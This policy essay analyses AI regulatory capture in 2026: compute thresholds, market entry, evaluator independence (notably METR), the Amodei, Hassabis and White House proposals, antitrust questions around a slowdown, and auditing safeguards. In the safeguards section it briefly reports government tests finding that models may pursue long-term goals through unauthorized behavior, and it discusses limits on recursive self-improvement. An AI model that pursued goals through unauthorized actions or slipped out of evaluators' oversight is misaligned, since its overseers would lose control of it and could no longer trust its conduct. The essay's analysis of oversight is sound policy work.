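SB 1047 treated 10²⁶ operations as costing about $100 million in 2024. At this rate, the same computation would cost about $39 million in 2026, $15 million in 2028 and $6 million in 2030. The calculation is rough because the two growth rates are estimates, and a shortage of chips could keep prices high. But an ordinary start-up may be able to reach by the end of the decade a threshold that only giant companies could reach in 2024.

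In the three states, the revenue test would exempt that start-up from all but the lightest duties. The test may also cover more companies as the AI market grows, but a company with $500 million in revenue can afford a compliance team even if it spends little on training.

The European threshold is more likely to become a problem because it is ten times lower and has no revenue test. The Commission estimated in 2024 that reaching it cost tens of millions of euros. If it cost €20 million then, it would cost about €3 million by 2028. A small company could then face the EU's duties for models with systemic risk, unless the Commission had raised the threshold.

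Publishers of open weights have another reason to worry, because as computing gets cheaper, more of their models will cross the European threshold and lose the AI Act's open-source exemption, even if the publishers don't grow. They would also have to assess and reduce risks from copies they can't control.

Companies that adapt someone else's model could also come under the state laws, because those laws count fine-tuning together with the original training run. A start-up might download an open model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and add 1 percent more training, which would cost about $470,000 at the 2026 price estimated above. On one reading, it would then have developed a frontier model. SB 1047 avoided this by setting a separate, high threshold for fine-tuning. The revenue test again limits the damage, but a legislature that wants to spare small fine-tuners could copy that threshold.

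### The market in 2026

Rivals seem to be keeping up with the leading AI developers, which would be unlikely if regulation had already entrenched a few of them. The R Street Institute counted about 15 companies at or near the technical lead. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were only about four months behind the best closed ones.

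Neither figure shows that the laws are harmless. California's law had applied for only a few months by then, and its heaviest duties cover few companies. The open-weight lag is also weak evidence about how small newcomers are faring, because large companies can publish weights too. If Chinese developers kept publishing models as good as Kimi K3, a law could drive American start-ups out of open-weight AI without changing the lag. The number of new companies that train models near the frontier would be a better measure of entrenchment.

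Other barriers to entry are older than these laws and probably much higher. In 2023, Vipra and Korinek rejected a Google engineer's claim, in a leaked memo, that the leading developers had no significant protection from competitors. They cited the cost of training, the limited supply of computing power, data and skilled researchers, and the advantages of being first. They also listed the backers of five AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Large technology companies had invested in all five, and Nvidia, whose chips most of the industry needs, had invested in three.

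European start-ups also have trouble raising money at home. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* puts annual venture capital investment over the past decade at 0.2 percent of GDP in the EU and 0.7 percent in the United States. Jia and colleagues count 137 American venture funds larger than $1 billion since 2013, compared with 11 in the EU. For a European developer that needs $1 billion for a training run, raising the money is a much bigger problem than paying for a safety framework, though a law that discouraged American investors would make fundraising harder.

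Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition in the separate market for models behind the frontier, because the cost of entry is lower there. An exemption for smaller developers therefore protects competition where it is strongest.

Frontier developers may have less time to spare than money. If open-weight models are four months behind, a rule that delayed each of them by two months would widen the gap to six months, even if complying cost almost nothing. The federal approval system that Sanders and Casar propose might cause such a delay.

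## Ties between developers, funders and evaluators

A safety law with low compliance costs can still fail if the people who check compliance depend on the companies they check. Illinois will soon require yearly audits by private firms, California is setting up a registry of AI auditors, and the leading developers have begun to admit outside evaluators to their offices. Wei and colleagues list influence over such private regulators as a separate channel of capture.

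Developers can influence evaluators most obviously through money. An auditor that a developer chooses and pays may avoid harsh findings to keep the client. But an evaluator who takes no money may still hope for a job at the company, or need its permission to test unreleased models. Evaluators and developers may also be friends who share a worldview, and so tend to believe each other without anyone asking for a favor. Most of these ties lead to rule-weakening capture, because they make the checks gentler while the written rule stays the same.

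### The rating agencies before 2008

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Agencies such as Moody's sold their ratings to investors until about 1970, when they began to charge the companies whose bonds they rated. From 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) officially recognized a few agencies, and financial regulators wrote those agencies' ratings into their rules. A high rating became close to a permit, because many banks and pension funds could not easily buy securities that lacked one.

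When banks packaged home loans into securities, they could ask several agencies for a preliminary rating and hire the most generous, so a strict agency lost the fee to a competitor. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up after the crash, found that in 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day. Of the securities that got the top rating that year, 83 percent later lost it.

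Conflicts of interest don't explain all of these errors. The rating agencies' models underestimated the chance of a nationwide fall in house prices, as did many people with no fees at stake. But an agency that earned more by approving securities had little reason to question an assumption that made approval easier. Official recognition also kept new agencies out, so the system protected the existing agencies while making their ratings less reliable.

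Illinois's auditors will resemble the rating agencies in the most important respect, because each developer will choose and pay its own auditor. The state bans payment that depends on the audit's findings, but this doesn't remove an auditor's fear of losing the next contract.

### The proposals of 2026

Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, that AI progress should slow enough for safety work to keep up. He restated the essay's three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): companies should give evaluators the same access as employees, democratic governments and industry should jointly govern the pace of AI, and the United States should seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls.

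These embedded evaluators would get "desks in our offices, access badges, and company laptops", as quoted in Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). Anthropic committed to this step immediately, and OpenAI followed within a day. The second step is harder because antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree on. According to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026), Amodei therefore asked for a waiver that would let them discuss joint limits on pace.

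The second essay, of November 30, sets out five principles for a federal law. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary from Hot Air, summarizes them. Developers would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies, or private groups they license, would test the models, and every frontier company would have to host embedded evaluators. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. This "speed limit" is meant to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human involvement. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, reports that Anthropic already observes a 14-day version. Finally, an agency would set safety requirements for each level of capability and could block models that don't meet them.

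That power to block would go well beyond the state laws, and open-source advocates have more to fear from it than from any other part of the proposal. A developer looking for weak rules would also have the least reason to propose it.

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, had suggested a different structure in July, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers and is funded by them. According to Le360's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l’IA* (2026), AI companies would fund the new body, and its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-model developers. The most advanced companies would have to submit new models for review before selling them. The Trump administration was considering a similar watchdog that month, according to Claims Journal's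 *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

FINRA is less self-governing than the comparison suggests. Law professor Andrew Tuch told Le360 that the SEC must approve its rules. An AI version without a public agency above it would lack this check. Steele (2026) argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian AI developer Cohere, objected that a small group of AI companies shouldn't set the rules for everyone.

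The government chose a weaker arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, and the companies will meet to develop the standards themselves.

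| Proposal | Who checks the developer | What can follow a bad finding | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators (Amodei, September) | An outside group that the developer admits | The group publishes it | None yet |
| Five principles (Amodei, November) | Government agencies or groups they license | The government blocks the model | Needs an act of Congress |
| FINRA-style body (Hassabis, July) | The industry-funded body | The model may not go on sale | Needs an act of Congress |
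| White House Accord (September) | An auditor that works with the developer | A board committee has the problem fixed | None |

Of these, the accord most easily fits rule-weakening capture. The companies choose their auditors, write the standards and face no penalty. They can also point to the president's signature when someone proposes a law. But the text acknowledges that legislators may later want to turn these steps into law.

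### Slowing down together

David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture a year earlier, answered the September essay the next day. He called Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly and told them to go ahead and slow down, in a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). He accused them of pretending to need antitrust relief so that they could "form a cartel". If they refused to act without their preferred regulation, he would take it as "just another bid for regulatory capture".

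The suspicion is reasonable, because companies that agree to develop products more slowly are agreeing to compete less. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Critics on the left agree, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

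Sacks's own advice shows why the companies might want legal protection, though. He wrote that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it", but antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Within a week, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) for allegedly agreeing to slow AI. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs based their complaint on the companies' public statements. The companies face a real legal risk, even though the suit may fail.

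How much antitrust protection the companies need depends on what they want to discuss. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, has said that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. In 2014 the government issued guidance that let companies share technical information about cyberattacks, and Mondaq suggests it as a model for AI. But that guidance may not cover an agreement about when to train or release models. An article on Lawfare recommends guidance telling officials to weigh the benefits of good-faith safety research against any harm to competition, instead of treating the research as automatically illegal.

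Amodei publicly asked for a narrow antitrust waiver, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The opening of Koenig's report doesn't attribute that request to Anthropic, but a test for capture should check for differences like the one between a narrow waiver and a broad exemption.

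A voluntary cartel would have trouble lasting, because if Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down, Meta and the Chinese developers could keep going and catch up. Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, doubts that one will form, partly because Mark Zuckerberg does not want to join. The leaders would gain a lasting advantage only if the law also slowed their competitors. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that the plan for evaluators would do this, since Anthropic accepts a cost voluntarily and then asks governments to impose it on competitors. It calls this raising rivals' costs and casts Anthropic as both the preacher, who supports a rule on moral grounds, and the bootlegger, who profits from it.

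Whether such a law would hurt small rivals depends on its threshold. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* claims that regulation will "strangle new companies in the cradle", but Amodei says the rules he supports apply entirely or mostly to frontier companies. A critic quoted by Hot Air disputes this, saying that sample legislation from Anthropic sets the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, about 1 percent of what today's leading models use. At the rough 2026 price of $39 million for 10²⁶ operations, reaching that threshold would cost about $4 million. A law with that threshold and no revenue test would support the charge of barrier-raising capture, but only the text of the draft could confirm that Anthropic asked for such a law.

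The speed limit raises a similar drafting problem. If a "significantly more capable" model means one that beats the industry's best model, the wait would slow only the leaders. If it means one that beats the company's own previous model, a follower would have to wait each time it tried to catch up.

### Liability, state law and the charge of weakness

Townhall complained that the September essay left out product liability. It argued that large companies easily absorb the fixed cost of audits, while liability grows with what a product does and would cost Anthropic more. Sacks accused the companies of wanting "a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability". The point about fixed costs is sound, but the essay did not ask for protection from liability merely by failing to mention it.

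Amodei answers the complaint directly in the November essay, writing that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He also wants federal law to be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. A company that wanted a legal shield, like the one legislators removed from California's SB 813, would have little reason to write this.

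Anthropic's private requests were less generous to the states. A draft bill it had shared with Congress leaked before the November essay appeared. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz writes that the draft would have displaced so much state law that it was "not clearly superior to passing nothing". Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI safety laws, said the draft seemed to set an enormously high bar for the federal government to block a model. The draft is evidence of rule-weakening capture in progress, and better evidence of Anthropic's aims than an essay. Amodei may have changed his position after the criticism, and a revised draft would show whether he had.

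Congress is divided on the same point. The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would bar states from imposing new requirements for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). On November 19, Trahan proposed allowing stricter state laws to remain in force.

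Critics who want a much greater slowdown consider even the November principles too weak. Westover and Sheffield were responding to these principles when they warned about "a stamp of approval." Mowshowitz supports most of the principles but doubts that audits and risk reports will have consequences. He points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 that is separate from its own safety policy. Calvin says this framework contains nothing binding about models that Anthropic uses internally, so an auditor who checked the company against it could miss the most important risks.

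Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also objects to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank examiners. Examiners influence banks because serious government penalties back them up, and a voluntary evaluator has no such backing. The objection is strong against the September plan and the accord. It is weaker against the November principles, which would let the government stop a model, although an agency might hesitate to use that power.

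### Is METR independent?

Six employees of METR, the nonprofit that grew out of ARC Evals, began working inside Anthropic in October 2026. Sacks had already called METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". According to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR*, METR says it takes no money from the companies whose models it evaluates or from their employees. It raised $71 million from donors in the six months to August.

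Kevin Bass, a Substack writer, makes the most elaborate accusation. He argues that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help fund charities that support METR, and that METR's favorable reviews then raise the value of those shares. Protos reported this argument in *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* but did not verify it. The table separates the established ties from the alleged ones.

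| Claimed tie | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Developers fund METR | METR denies it; Bass alleges only indirect funding |
| Developers give METR free model access | El Destape confirms this for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta |
| METR's staff come from the developers | True of some; its founder, Beth Barnes, worked at DeepMind and OpenAI |
| Moskovitz's foundation holds Anthropic shares | Moskovitz confirms it; Forbes put the holding at up to 0.8 percent of the company |
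| Money from those shares reaches METR | Unproven; the head of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving says the shares did not go to it |
| Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funds METR | The American Conservative says so but gives no amount |
| Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded that grantmaker, works at Anthropic and is married to its president | The American Conservative reports it; this is a tie to a possible funder, not to METR itself |
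| Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it | The American Conservative alone reports the sum |

Some of the accusations are careless. Townhall says that Moskovitz led Anthropic's first major funding round, but Anthropic's 2021 announcement named Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor and Moskovitz as one of several participants. It also lists Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as an investor, and El Destape names his philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences, among METR's funders. This link between an Anthropic investor and METR is better documented than the one Bass describes, but it doesn't show that Schmidt still owns shares in Anthropic or influences METR's work.

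A 0.8 percent stake in Anthropic would have been worth more than $7 billion at the company's May valuation, so a foundation that owned it would have a substantial financial interest in Anthropic's success. Moskovitz replies that he does not benefit personally, which answers a charge of greed but not the whole concern, because a foundation also wants more money for its causes. To establish influence, however, a critic would need to show that a donor pressured METR or that METR judged Anthropic more leniently than other developers. METR's published work is mixed. According to Mowshowitz, it questioned the methods behind one of Anthropic's risk reports but agreed that the risk was low.

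Access is a more immediate source of dependence than donations. METR could replace a donor, but it can't evaluate an unreleased model without the developer's consent. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describes terms that reduce this problem. METR's staff can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk evaluators, and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can remove passages only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it considers the cuts excessive. Customer data, legal advice and the design of the models are off limits to METR. Mowshowitz thinks this falls short of the employee-like access the companies promised.

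Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC article in Formosa Deportiva. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators will learn less even when they have access to the office, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

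Anthropic says its evaluators must own no shares in the company and must not depend on it financially or operationally. METR appears to meet the financial part of this standard, but it less clearly meets the operational part because developers give it free use of the models it tests.

### Safeguards

**Having the state assign or pay auditors** would remove the rating agencies' central conflict of interest and so address rule-weakening capture. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less.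 An AI regulator would find the rechecking harder, because nobody can measure a model's safety as reliably as smoke. Public payment would also spare smaller developers the fee, which would reduce entrenchment.

A cooling-off period, which bans evaluators from joining a company soon after evaluating it, makes a future job there less valuable as a reward for leniency. Jess Cornaggia and colleagues found in 2016 that credit rating analysts who moved to a company they had rated had inflated its ratings before they left. The drawbacks of a ban would be greater in AI, where few people have the necessary skills and many of them started at the developers. A ban also would not affect existing friendships between evaluators and developers' staff.

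METR could answer much of the criticism by listing every large grant with its amount and asking major donors to declare their holdings in AI companies. Critics with investments in rival companies could disclose those too. Illinois already requires auditors to disclose their conflicts of interest. Disclosure can reveal an interest in strict rules as easily as an interest in weak ones, but it doesn't remove the conflict, and the public may not know how much to discount the advice.

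Officials who can test models themselves rely less on companies' accounts, which makes it harder for companies to capture regulators and weaken the rules. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), the law professor Kevin Frazier cites British government tests that found models may pursue long-term goals through unauthorized behavior. These tests are good evidence that public staff can find serious problems, but not that a government will act on them. Frazier thinks existing government systems are poorly suited to the job. The agency in Amodei's November plan could hardly decide which models to block without its own experts.

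Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that a public interest group should be able to see everything the regulator sees, take part in negotiations, and take companies to court when the regulator won't. A company would then have to win over the group as well as the officials, and a rival organization could compete to replace the group if it became too friendly with the company. Support for this proposal is mostly theoretical, and its effect would also depend on which group was chosen. Open-source developers, whom Hassabis wanted on his board, would guard against capture that raises barriers to entry, while a group that wants to pause AI development would guard against weak enforcement. Such a right would have helped civil society groups in Brussels during the drafting of the Code of Practice.

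A law that lapses unless legislators renew it can't protect incumbents for forty years by inertia, as airline regulation did. Expiry would also force a review of compute thresholds as computing gets cheaper. But each renewal gives the industry another chance to weaken the law, so pause advocates have reason to prefer permanent duties with regular reviews. The case for an expiry date is stronger for preemption, because expiry would return power to the states if the federal rules proved inadequate. The length of the preemption would still matter. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, objected to a three-year limit on state laws in the federal bill because "three years is a lifetime in AI".
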